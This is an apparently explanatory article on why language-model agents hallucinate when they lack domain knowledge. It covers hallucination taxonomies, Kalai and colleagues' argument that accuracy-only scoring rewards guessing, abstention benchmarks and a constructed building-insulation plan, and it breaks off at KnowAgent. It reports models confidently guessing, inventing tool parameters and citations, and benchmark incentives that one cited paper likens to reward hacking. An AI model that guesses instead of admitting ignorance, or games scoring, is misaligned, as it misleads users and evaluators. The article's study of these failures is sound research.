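# Hallucination in language-model agents that lack domain knowledge, and whether multi-agent collaboration reduces it

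## Agents, plans, hallucinations and knowledge gaps

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage one piece at a time. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop in which it plans, acts through tools such as a search engine or a booking system, reads the result and plans again. A plan is an ordered list of steps for reaching a goal, together with the assumptions those steps rely on.

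A language model hallucinates when it presents a claim, a step or a tool call as sound although the facts or its own inputs do not support it. In a chat, the damage is often one wrong answer, but an agent can build further steps on the error and finish with a plan that cannot work. One source of such errors is a knowledge gap, meaning a fact or rule of a field that the task requires and the agent lacks. Developers often respond by adding more agents, which are assigned specialist roles and check one another's work. The evidence on whether this reduces hallucination is mixed.

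### The agent loop

*Requesting Expert Reasoning* (Wang, He and Lu, 2026) describes an agent that has to craft a stone pickaxe in Minecraft, a video game researchers use to test agents. The agent writes a plan: find stone, mine stone, craft the tool. It turns the current step into a command, observes how the game world changes, and revises the plan. The plan fails because mining stone requires a pickaxe, and the agent doesn't have one.

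Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey of the field, put this loop into notation. They treat it as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made by an agent that cannot see the full state of its environment. At step $t$ the environment is in a true state $s_t$. The agent has only a belief state $b_t$, its internal picture of the situation, and a goal $g$. From these it generates a plan and then an action:

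$$p_t = \Phi(b_t, g), \qquad a_t = E(b_t, p_t)$$

The environment returns a reward $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$, which scores the action, and moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with a probability that depends on $s_t$ and $a_t$. The agent forms an observation $o_{t+1}$ of the new state and adds it to its memory. An update function $L_B$ then combines the old belief state with the updated memory, the action, the reward and the observation to produce a new belief state $b_{t+1}$. The agent makes its next plan from this new belief state.

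The equation for the plan does not include the true state $s_t$, so a plan can fit the agent's beliefs perfectly and still fail in the world. The equation also has no separate symbol for what the model learned in training. That knowledge fits most naturally inside $\Phi$, the function that turns beliefs and a goal into a plan. On that reading, ignorance of the pickaxe rule is a defect in $\Phi$ that nothing in the belief state $b_t$ makes up for. Feedback from a failed attempt does reach the belief state, but it may show only that the agent got no stone, not why.

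### Types of hallucination

Lin and colleagues sort agent hallucinations by the stage of the loop at which they arise, and illustrate each type with a short case:

- **Reasoning:** the agent produces a plausible plan that is logically flawed or unsupported. It chooses a lawn for a picnic because the lawn is open all day, without establishing that picnics are allowed there.
- **Execution:** the agent treats a step as done when it is not, typically after calling a tool that does not exist or adding a parameter that the tool does not accept.
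- **Perception:** the agent's internal observation departs from the environment. It places a chair to the left of a bookshelf when the chair stands to the right.
- **Memorization:** the agent relies on outdated, invented or mixed-up memories, and lists today's meeting under tomorrow.
- **Communication:** agents pass on inaccurate or misleading messages. A request for a "code review" becomes an "old review" after three retellings.

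Planning hallucinations are plausible plans that cannot work or that rest on invented facts, objects or rules. They belong to the reasoning type. Lin and colleagues divide this type further into misreading the goal, breaking it into the wrong subtasks, and generating a bad plan for a subtask. They list confident planning beyond the limits of the agent's knowledge as one cause of bad plans. *AgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for finding the step at which an agent's work went wrong, instead has separate categories for planning, retrieval, reasoning, human interaction and tool use. Because the categories differ, counts of "planning" or "reasoning" hallucinations are hard to compare across studies.

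Errors at any of these stages can also be divided into factuality errors and faithfulness errors. Factuality errors conflict with established knowledge of the world or have no basis in it. Faithfulness errors conflict with something the model received, such as a document or an instruction, or with the model's own reasoning. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (Jang, Joshi and Yu, 2026) gives medical examples. The claim that metformin is the first-line therapy for type 1 diabetes is a factuality error, because metformin is the first-line therapy for type 2. A made-up frequency, such as "roughly 12%" of cases, is also a factuality error if no reference can support or refute it. The claim that a patient has a history of heart failure is a faithfulness error if the patient's records contradict or omit it.

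Any agent that reads the records carefully can find the heart-failure error, but finding the metformin error requires knowing the medical fact. A claim can also be faithful to the document an agent received and still be false, if the document is wrong.

### What counts as a knowledge gap

An agent has a knowledge gap when its task needs a fact or rule of a field that is neither in its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusted) nor in its context (the text in front of it). Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, use the term in nearly the same way, for missing or outdated information in a model. The pickaxe rule is a simple case. Wang and colleagues add a less tidy one, in which an agent that has learned the rule and made a wooden pickaxe may still wander the surface without finding stone because it doesn't know to dig down, as players do. Such practical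 know-how counts as knowledge of the field as much as the written rule does, although a reference work is less likely to contain it.

Three other failures can produce an equally bad plan, and each calls for a different repair.

An agent can make a reasoning error even when it has all the facts it needs. In another of Lin and colleagues' cases, a user asks for a picnic for ten people with a food budget of 500 yuan. The agent plans to choose a venue and buy the food but includes no step for adding up the cost, though it needed no further knowledge of picnics or prices to do so.

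Missing information about the current situation is a defect in the belief state $b_t$. Wang and colleagues' agent sets out to gather wood in a desert with no trees. It may already know that wood comes from trees, but it needs accurate information about its surroundings. *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (2023) reports the same failure in a bomb-disposal game, where agents went looking for bombs that their team had already defused. When the agents wrote out their beliefs about the game, invalid actions fell by 50.7%, which suggests that the errors came much more from losing track of the game than from not knowing the rules.

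An unclear instruction leaves the goal $g$ itself underspecified. If a user asks for "a table on Friday" without naming a city, the agent has to ask, because even an expert in restaurants couldn't know which city the user means.

These cases overlap in practice, and scoring only success or failure cannot separate them. A rough way to tell them apart is to ask whether the plan could be fixed by a rule of the field, another pass over the same facts, an observation, or an answer from the user. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) draws a related distinction in its questions, with categories for factual gaps, outdated knowledge, the border between factual gaps and reasoning failures, and values missing from a supplied document.

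A model can store a fact in its trained parameters and still fail to produce it. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked three small models each question six times. They classed a case as ignorance if no answer was correct. If all six were correct, they asked again with altered prompts, and the models then gave wrong answers in 4% to 24% of cases. Adding an instruction to be factual and precise corrected between 9% and 51% of these errors, depending on the model and the setting, but only 0.8% to 3.2% of the cases classed as ignorance. Their method leaves out the many facts that a model gets right only some of the time, so the contrast is sharper than it would be in everyday use.

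Larger models store many more facts, so their failures shift from missing knowledge to failed recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if a model could reproduce it when given the passage that originally led up to it, and as known only if the model also answered four questions about it, in two wordings and in both directions (which band first played at this club, and at which club did this band first play). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning before the answer, such models could not recall 25% to 33% of them. Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly.

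When copies of the same model collaborate, a second copy asked in different words may recall a stored fact that the first missed, but it can't supply a fact the model doesn't have. Wikipedia facts are also among the most likely to be stored, since developers tend to favour Wikipedia as training material. The results are therefore weak evidence about a hospital's internal protocol or a rule that changed last month, where true gaps are more likely.

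Adding the missing fact to a model's context usually closes the knowledge gap, but not always. *KScope* (2025) found that supporting text raised the share of consistently correct knowledge across all the models and datasets it tested, but that some models resorted to guessing when given long passages.

### How developers arrange several agents

Multi-agent systems differ mainly in what each agent reads and which agents decide the final answer. The table lists the basic forms, largely following the systems Jang and colleagues built and the definitions in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). The baseline is a single agent doing the same task.

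| Arrangement | Who reads what | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | Each agent reads only the task. An aggregator receives all the outputs. | The aggregator, which in Kim and colleagues' version joins the outputs without comparing them |
| Panel | Each specialist reads the task. A moderator reads the task and every answer. | The moderator |
| Debate | Each agent reads the task and, in every round, its peers' latest answers. | The group by consensus, or a final aggregator |
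| Orchestrator with workers | The orchestrator reads the whole task and all results. Each worker reads its subtask. | The orchestrator |
| Layered proposers | Proposers read the task. Refiners also read all the proposals. An aggregator reads the refined answers. | The aggregator |

Running agents independently produces more attempts but no checking. In a debate, every agent checks the others, which takes many messages. The layered form goes back to *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024), in which an aggregator writes a new answer from the agents' proposals. This did better than having the same model pick the best proposal. However, the aggregator can lose a good proposal when it writes the new answer. *VeriMoA* (2025), which adapts the design to writing hardware code, calls this a critical weakness of the standard version.

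Orchestrators are common in working products. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) judges that centrally controlled designs dominated in 2025, based on published case studies from one software platform. The orchestrator is the weak point of these designs. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that workers generally cannot see the full task, so if the orchestrator divides the work badly, the mistake affects everything they return.

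A system's diagram does not show whether its agents differ in what they know. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, every agent uses the same model, and only the prompts and connections vary. Other systems combine different models, or give each agent its own documents and tools. The agents in any of these systems may be called "specialists".

### The claim that specialists remove these errors

*AI Multi-Agent Interoperability Extension for Managing Multiparty Conversations* (2024) argues for collaboration on the grounds that an agent with specialist knowledge can use its own data or expertise to confirm or refute another agent's factual claim. *Navigating the Risks* (2024), a survey of threats to agents, reports that many agent frameworks use such cross-checking to limit hallucination. By the same argument, specialist agents that check each other's plans would remove the errors that knowledge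 gaps cause. This works only if another agent has the missing fact and notices that the plan violates it, and the planning agent heeds the correction.

The argument for cross-checking depends on specialists having their own training data or sources, so that one agent may have a fact another lacks. Many systems supply only a role prompt, which tells an agent to act as an expert but adds no new information. Feng and colleagues built two kinds of reviewer. In one version, the same model wrote a passage of background knowledge on a given domain and then reviewed the answer with that passage in view. In the other, different models reviewed the answer. A same-model reviewer can bring up facts that the model failed to recall in its first attempt, but it cannot supply facts that the model never stored, because the planner and checker both lack them.

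To notice the error, the checker has to recall the rule while reading another agent's plan and see enough of the plan to apply it. If an orchestrator gives a worker only the subtask "mine stone", a worker that knows mining stone requires a pickaxe may assume that an earlier step provides one. Only an agent that sees the whole plan can tell that no step does.

A correction from another agent helps only if the receiving agent heeds it. In Lin and colleagues' multi-agent version of the loop, the message $q_t^{j \to i}$ from agent $j$ is one more input to agent $i$'s belief update, alongside agent $i$'s own memory and observations. The equation doesn't guarantee that the message will override them. The rules for combining answers can also block a correction. Jang and colleagues' moderator keeps only conclusions that at least two of its three specialists independently support. This protects the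 group from a claim that one specialist invented, but if only one specialist knows that stone requires a pickaxe, the moderator discards that correction too.

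## Why a model fills a knowledge gap instead of reporting it

A model that lacks the knowledge it needs could abstain (decline to answer or act), but models often guess instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

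Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that both stages of training contribute to hallucination. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a large corpus, and they argue that this makes some false statements unavoidable in the resulting base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model so that it follows instructions and gives better answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use after pretraining reward guessing.

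### Facts that appear only once in training

Unlike spelling, birthdays follow no pattern that a model can learn from examples, so if someone's birthday is missing from the training text, the model can't infer it from other people's birthdays. A base model still learns that sentences about birthdays usually end in a specific date, so it produces one.

To derive a bound, Kalai and colleagues relate writing valid statements to judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can serve as such a judge, because it assigns each statement a probability, and every statement above a threshold can count as "valid". Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible false ones, and set the threshold at $1/|E|$. The share of false statements in the model's output then satisfies

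$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ ("is it valid") is the model's error rate when it judges an equal mix of valid training statements and random false ones, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so $|V|/|E|$ is only 1/364. A well-calibrated model that can't tell right dates from wrong ones must therefore write many wrong dates.

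Facts that appear only once in the training data help estimate how many facts the model never saw. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in a training set are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. By a method that goes back to Alan Turing, there is then about a 20% chance that the next birthday from the same source is new to the model. This estimate holds even if the model has memorized the birthdays that appear once.

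Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, $\text{sr}$. They prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $E_c$ is the set of wrong answers to question $c$ and $N$ is the number of training examples. For a perfectly calibrated model, a singleton rate of 20% and 364 wrong dates per person, the floor is about 18% with 100 million examples but under 8% with one million. The simpler version of the claim, that such a model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays, is thus an approximation for very large datasets.

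The bound needs several assumptions:

- **Arbitrary facts:** the right answer to each question is random and independent of the others. In many fields one rule follows partly from another, so a model may infer a rule it never saw.
- **One wording:** each fact can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucinations when there are several.
- **Ideal data:** the training text contains no errors, and the questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. They expect higher error rates where this fails, too.
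- **Calibration:** $\delta$ is small. This means that the total probability the model gives to answers above the threshold is close to the share of the training distribution that those answers make up. Pretraining pushes towards this, because a miscalibrated model could reduce its training loss simply by scaling those probabilities up or down.

The result applies only to base models because it requires calibration. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated. A program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions and declines all others doesn't hallucinate either. Post-training can therefore reduce errors below the lower bound by giving up calibration.

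In simulations for *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns found that the hallucination rate rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared once in the training data. When they made the model less calibrated by giving extra weight to 312 examples, about 6% of the corpus, hallucination fell by half in some cases. Both results fit the theory, but the simulations were much simpler than training a commercial model.

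A model can get a fact wrong even when the fact appears many times in the training data. Publications are usually listed in many places, such as CVs, journal websites and other papers' references, yet models are notorious for inventing citations. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the argument published in *Nature*, suggests that the model itself may be at fault, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The singleton rate therefore gives little information about a field's well-documented rules and more about one-off details, such as a decision recorded only in the minutes of a town meeting.

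### Why guessing raises the score

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, and several methods do reduce hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models works against these methods. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

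"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. In the tenth, WildBench, an admission of ignorance could earn 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could earn 5 or 6. The problem also affects tests of agents such as SWE-bench, which gives a broken software repair the same score as a statement that the model doesn't know how to fix the problem.

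The remedy they propose is to penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a chosen confidence threshold. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score of a guess is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Multiplying the expected score by $1-t$ gives $p - t$, so guessing scores better than abstaining only when $p$ is greater than $t$. For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. (The 2025 preprint gives it as 2, but its own formula and the *Nature* version give 3.) If a model has a 30% chance of being right, a guess has an expected score of $0.3 \times 1 - 0.7 \times 3 = -1.8$, so the model should abstain. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the same guess has an expected score of $+0.3$.

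The scoring rule can change which of two models ranks higher. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, although it made more than three times as many errors. When the prompt asked for a best guess even if unsure, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%.

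A second experiment tested a simple check against hallucination on four leading models. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The table shows the results when the prompt did not mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores, so rounding may put them off by about a point.

| Model | Correct, without check | Wrong, without check | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check |
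|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer choosing between versions by accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check improved the score at every penalty tested. With no penalty, the model used the check to pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

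Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer doesn't stop it from guessing too often. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. Abstaining at the right times requires a good estimate of the chance of being right, as well as an incentive to abstain.

### Objections to the argument

These experiments show that accuracy scoring favours models that guess, but not that it caused today's models to guess. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and its incentive not to abstain, but do not separate them empirically. It proposes separating them by comparing obscure but real cases with unanswerable ones. The model is about equally unable to produce the fact in both, but the honest answer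 differs.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the incentive explanation. It argues that a language model can only guess, because it must always generate a continuation and has no internal mechanism for withholding one. However, "I don't know" is also a continuation, and GPT-5-mini gave a non-answer to 63% of the SimpleQA questions. The paper's objection is stronger against the idea that a model considers its score and decides to bluff. Kalai and colleagues' argument doesn't need that idea, since developers who keep the highest-scoring versions will favour guessing whether or not the model reasons about scores.

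Others hold that no scoring rule could eliminate hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarizes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match a computable ground truth on every possible input. The disagreement with Kalai and colleagues depends largely on how hallucination is defined. If it includes every departure from the true answer, an abstention seems to count as one. But a model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer some questions if only false statements count.

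Human ratings, like benchmarks, can reward guessing. Developers often train models on human ratings of their answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Changing how benchmarks score abstention would not change that preference. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that abstains well when a test states the penalty for wrong answers may not do so in ordinary use.

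### Internal signals of knowing

Rewarding abstention is unlikely to help much unless models have some information about the limits of their knowledge, and there is evidence that they do. In results reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards preferred answers.

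In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate directions, some of which a person can interpret. Some of these directions indicated whether the model recognized an entity, such as an athlete or a film, as one it could recall facts about.

Those directions also causally affected whether the chat version of the model refused to answer. Because the autoencoders were trained on the base model, Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism. Their initial analysis found that the directions disrupt later parts of the model that normally carry facts about an entity to the position where the model writes its answer.

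A model may recognize a famous athlete's name but lack information about where the athlete went to school. If recognizing the name is enough to suppress a refusal, the model will answer anyway and invent a school. The same signal could also lead a model to refuse a question it could have answered, because it doesn't recognize the name.

Recognizing an entity is a narrower ability than knowing what a task requires. The experiments concern named entities, but a rule of a field often has no name to recognize. In the Minecraft example, a model can recognize the words "stone" and "pickaxe" without detecting that it lacks the rule connecting them. So even where entity recognition stops a model from inventing biographies, it might not stop the model from planning overconfidently.

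### How often leading models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Jackson, Keating and colleagues at the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, measures models' factual knowledge and willingness to abstain. Its original version has 6,000 questions covering business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Models answer from memory, without search tools. One question, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces, asks what year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced a particular phrase. The prompt also states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

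Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, reports three figures for each model:

- **Accuracy** is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- **Hallucination rate** is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. It shows how often a model that fails to give the right answer gives a wrong one.
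- **Net score** rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and ignores abstentions. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model with equal numbers of right and wrong answers scores 0.

The net score corresponds to a penalty of one point, or $t = 0.5$. Feng and colleagues call the same calculation "effective reliability" and use it to judge systems in which several models decide whether to abstain.

At the start of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score. The table compares them. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published scores and definitions. The last column applies the three-point penalty from the worked example to the same answers.

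| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score | Score with a 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 | about 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 | about 45 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon. Of the questions each model failed to answer correctly, Claude answered most wrongly, while Gemini abstained on most. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. The last column is only a rough guide to that choice, because a model might abstain more if the prompt announced a heavier penalty for wrong answers.

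The most accurate model has not had the lowest hallucination rate in any ranking published in the past year. When the benchmark launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Grok 4 was the most accurate model and that Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, and Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. The website Live in the Future reported a hallucination rate of 86% for GPT-5.5, which would mean that it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly.

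A low hallucination rate does not imply much knowledge. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and an accuracy of zero. In August 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis reported was 1%, for the very small model MiniCPM5-1B. By November, the lowest was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because version 1.1 of the benchmark dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

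Artificial Analysis also publishes net scores for each of the six fields, and for individual programming languages within software engineering. Its charts scale the scores separately within each field, from the worst model to the best, so they can help a developer choose a model for legal or medical work. However, a model that places higher in law than in health does not necessarily make fewer errors in law.

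## How missing domain knowledge produces a flawed plan

To make a plan, an agent has to decide what the goal requires, which steps will reach it, what order they go in, which objects and tools to use, and whether the plan can work. A single rule of the field can affect all of these decisions, so not knowing it can damage the plan in several places.

### A constructed example

The following case is made up, and it simplifies the building physics. An owner asks an agent to plan internal insulation for a solid-brick house from 1900, so that it is warmer and cheaper to heat. The agent knows a lot about insulation, but not that vapour-tight materials can trap moisture in this kind of wall. The brick takes up rain and dries partly towards the room, and a vapour-tight layer on the inside blocks that route. Moisture can then build up and rot the ends of the floor beams that sit in the wall. The agent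 writes this plan:

1. Measure the outside walls and note what each room is used for.
2. Order foil-faced foam boards, which give the most insulation for their thickness.
3. Move radiators and sockets off the outside walls.
4. Strip the wallpaper and loose plaster.
5. Fix the boards to the brick.
6. Tape every joint so that no vapour can pass.
7. Cover the boards with plasterboard and a thin coat of plaster.
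8. Paint the walls with washable vinyl paint.
9. In spring, repair the leaking gutter and the cracked mortar outside.
10. Measure room temperature and heating use, and sign off the work if both meet their targets.

Steps 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10 are wrong, and the plan also lacks a step it needs.

The plan first goes wrong when the agent turns the owner's request into a target temperature and a target heating bill. The owner didn't ask for a dry wall, because a competent builder would take that for granted. Step 10 tests only the two targets, so the house could pass in its first winter while the beams were getting wetter.

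When the agent splits the goal into steps, it leaves out a moisture survey because nothing else in its plan depends on the result. The gutter repair in step 9 is sensible, but it should come first, followed by time for the wall to dry. An agent that doesn't connect the rain outside with the boards inside will leave outdoor work until the weather improves. The Minecraft agent that tries to mine stone without a pickaxe finds out immediately that it has no stone, whereas damage inside a wall may take years to show.

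The agent then chooses boards, tape and paint without considering moisture. Suppose the supplier's order form also has a field for the condition of the wall. The agent doesn't know that this affects which board is suitable, so it enters an invented parameter, "dry", without measuring. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) found similar substitutions in 900 records of real agents at work, where models guessed how a database was organized instead of inspecting it, and replaced things they could not find with plausible alternatives.

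Finally, the agent checks whether the plan can work. It finds that the boards fit, the supplier has them in stock, and each step seems to leave the wall ready for the next. But stripping loose plaster doesn't make a damp wall ready for boards. The agent misses this because it checks the plan with the same knowledge it used to write it.

The plan still reads well. Foil-faced boards need taped joints, so step 6 follows from step 2. A taped vapour-tight layer is also normal practice in many modern timber-frame walls, so the advice sounds familiar and would be right for a different house. More careful taping makes the outcome worse because it leaves the wall less able to dry.

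### How often plans fail at these stages

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, tested 12 models on 4,209 planning cases from 22 areas, including software, travel and financial modelling. In the main test, which has 1,109 cases, a model receives a request and a list of tools and writes the whole plan before any step runs. Gemini 3 Pro then judges the plan with a reference solution in view, and marks six types of error:

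- **Goal:** the plan misunderstands what the user wants.
- **Incomplete:** it leaves out part of the request.
- **Constraint:** it breaks an explicit instruction.
- **Logic:** a step lacks a prerequisite, comes in an impossible order or depends on circular reasoning.
- **Tool use:** it misunderstands what a tool does or what input the tool needs.
- **Hallucination:** it calls a tool that does not exist, states a false fact or uses a result that is not yet available.

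The table shows the percentage of plans from five of the models that were correct and the percentage that contained each error. One plan can contain several errors.

| Model | Correct | Goal | Incomplete | Constraint | Logic | Tool use | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 16.4 | 6.3 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 16.7 | 6.9 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
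| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 24.4 | 11.4 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 19.5 | 1.7 | 33.5 | 43.7 | 36.4 | 15.2 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 10.7 | 3.1 | 26.3 | 50.0 | 38.1 | 17.6 | 32.8 |

These models rarely misread the goal, and their most common error was breaking a stated constraint. They were all released in 2025 or earlier, so their error rates don't reflect the strongest current models.

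No column measures missing knowledge, as the insulation plan shows. The agent understands what the owner wants and breaks no explicit instruction. A judge who knew the rule would probably mark the missing survey and the late gutter repair as logic errors, and the invented "dry" as a hallucination. One gap in the agent's knowledge would then be counted in two columns, both of which also include errors unrelated to knowledge. GPT-5's hallucination rate of 3.8% therefore doesn't measure what share of its plans failed because it lacked a fact.

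Models sometimes hallucinate an object that the plan relies on. In one of Sun and colleagues' cases, a plan to compress a folder and send it over WeChat, a messaging app, used a search bar in a right-click menu that has none. Models also chose unsuitable tools that sounded relevant. When Sun and colleagues added two to ten useless tools with plausible names, the share of plans that were entirely correct fell from 77.3% to 55.4% for GPT-5 and from 79.3% to 67.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Part of this drop comes from the scoring, because the judge had to count any use of an added tool as an error, even if the rest of the plan worked.

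Another 400 cases were impossible and should have been refused. GPT-5 refused 89% of the time when a necessary image was missing, 80% when the constraints conflicted and 75% when a necessary tool was missing. It refused only 40% of the time when the request depended on information it did not have, such as an email address the user mentioned in a phone call. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 19% of the time when information was missing and 16% when a tool was missing. In all these cases, a careful reader could find the problem by comparing the request with the materials supplied. That comparison would not reveal a missing rule of the field, so models are likely to find it even harder to notice.

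### Why several steps fail together

If a plan has $n$ steps, each sound with probability $p$, and errors occur independently, the chance that the whole plan is sound is $p^n$. For ten steps that are each 98% likely to be sound, this gives

$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$$

Almost one plan in five would then contain an error, even though each step is very reliable.

A knowledge gap breaks the assumption of independence. In the insulation plan, five steps fail for the same reason, and an agent that learned the rule would probably change all five. Without independence, the 98% figure alone fixes only a range for the chance $P$ that all ten steps are sound:

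$$1 - 10 \times 0.02 = 0.80 \;\le\; P \;\le\; 0.98$$

Suppose a plan has ten steps and each step has a 2% chance of being wrong. The probability $P$ that the plan has no errors is 0.80 if no plan ever contains more than one error, and 0.98 if errors always occur together. For the same error rate per step, a shared cause makes flawed plans rarer but puts more errors in each one. A flawed plan has about 1.1 wrong steps on average if errors are independent, and ten in the extreme case where one knowledge gap makes every step wrong.

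The 98% is also an average over many tasks. An agent might reach it across thousands of building jobs because few involve old brick walls. On a job that does, an agent that doesn't know the vapour rule will get the affected steps right only by luck, however well it has done on other jobs.

Independent errors are often easier to spot because they tend to contradict the rest of the plan. If the agent ordered boards 5 cm thick but allowed 8 cm for them around the windows, a careful reader could see the mismatch without knowing anything about moisture. The five errors in the example fit together, so checking the plan for consistency won't reveal them. The same agent is likely to repeat them if asked to plan again, because it still lacks the same knowledge.

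Sun and colleagues' results give some evidence on how errors build up. In a separate test, models saw the record of a partly finished task and predicted the next one, two or three actions. The last column below is the cube of the one-action rate, which is the three-action rate we would expect if the actions were independent and equally difficult.

| Model | One action correct | Three actions correct | Three actions if independent |
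|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.3% | 67.3% | 66.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.3% | 70.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.0% | 63.7% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.0% | 40.0% |

The calculation that assumes independent errors works quite well over three actions, but this doesn't show that the errors were independent. Shared causes would raise the three-action rate, while having to predict later actions without seeing the results of earlier ones would lower it, and the two effects could cancel out.

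The calculation works much worse for whole plans. GPT-5 planned 74% of tasks with 6 to 10 steps correctly and 75% of tasks with more than 20 steps, though there were only about 50 of the longer tasks. If 74% were the success rate for eight independent steps, the rate for 21 steps would be about 46%. But GPT-4o fell from 21% to 4% between the same two groups. A plan's length alone therefore doesn't predict its chance of being sound, so $p^n$ is best used as a warning about long plans rather than as an estimate.

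### Tests that supply what is missing

The most direct way to test whether a knowledge gap causes bad plans is to fill the gap and change nothing else. *KnowAgent* (Zhu, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) comes close to this. It studies plans that break known rules or common sense, such as looking something up on a page before searching for the page, or picking up an apple without checking that there is one on the table.

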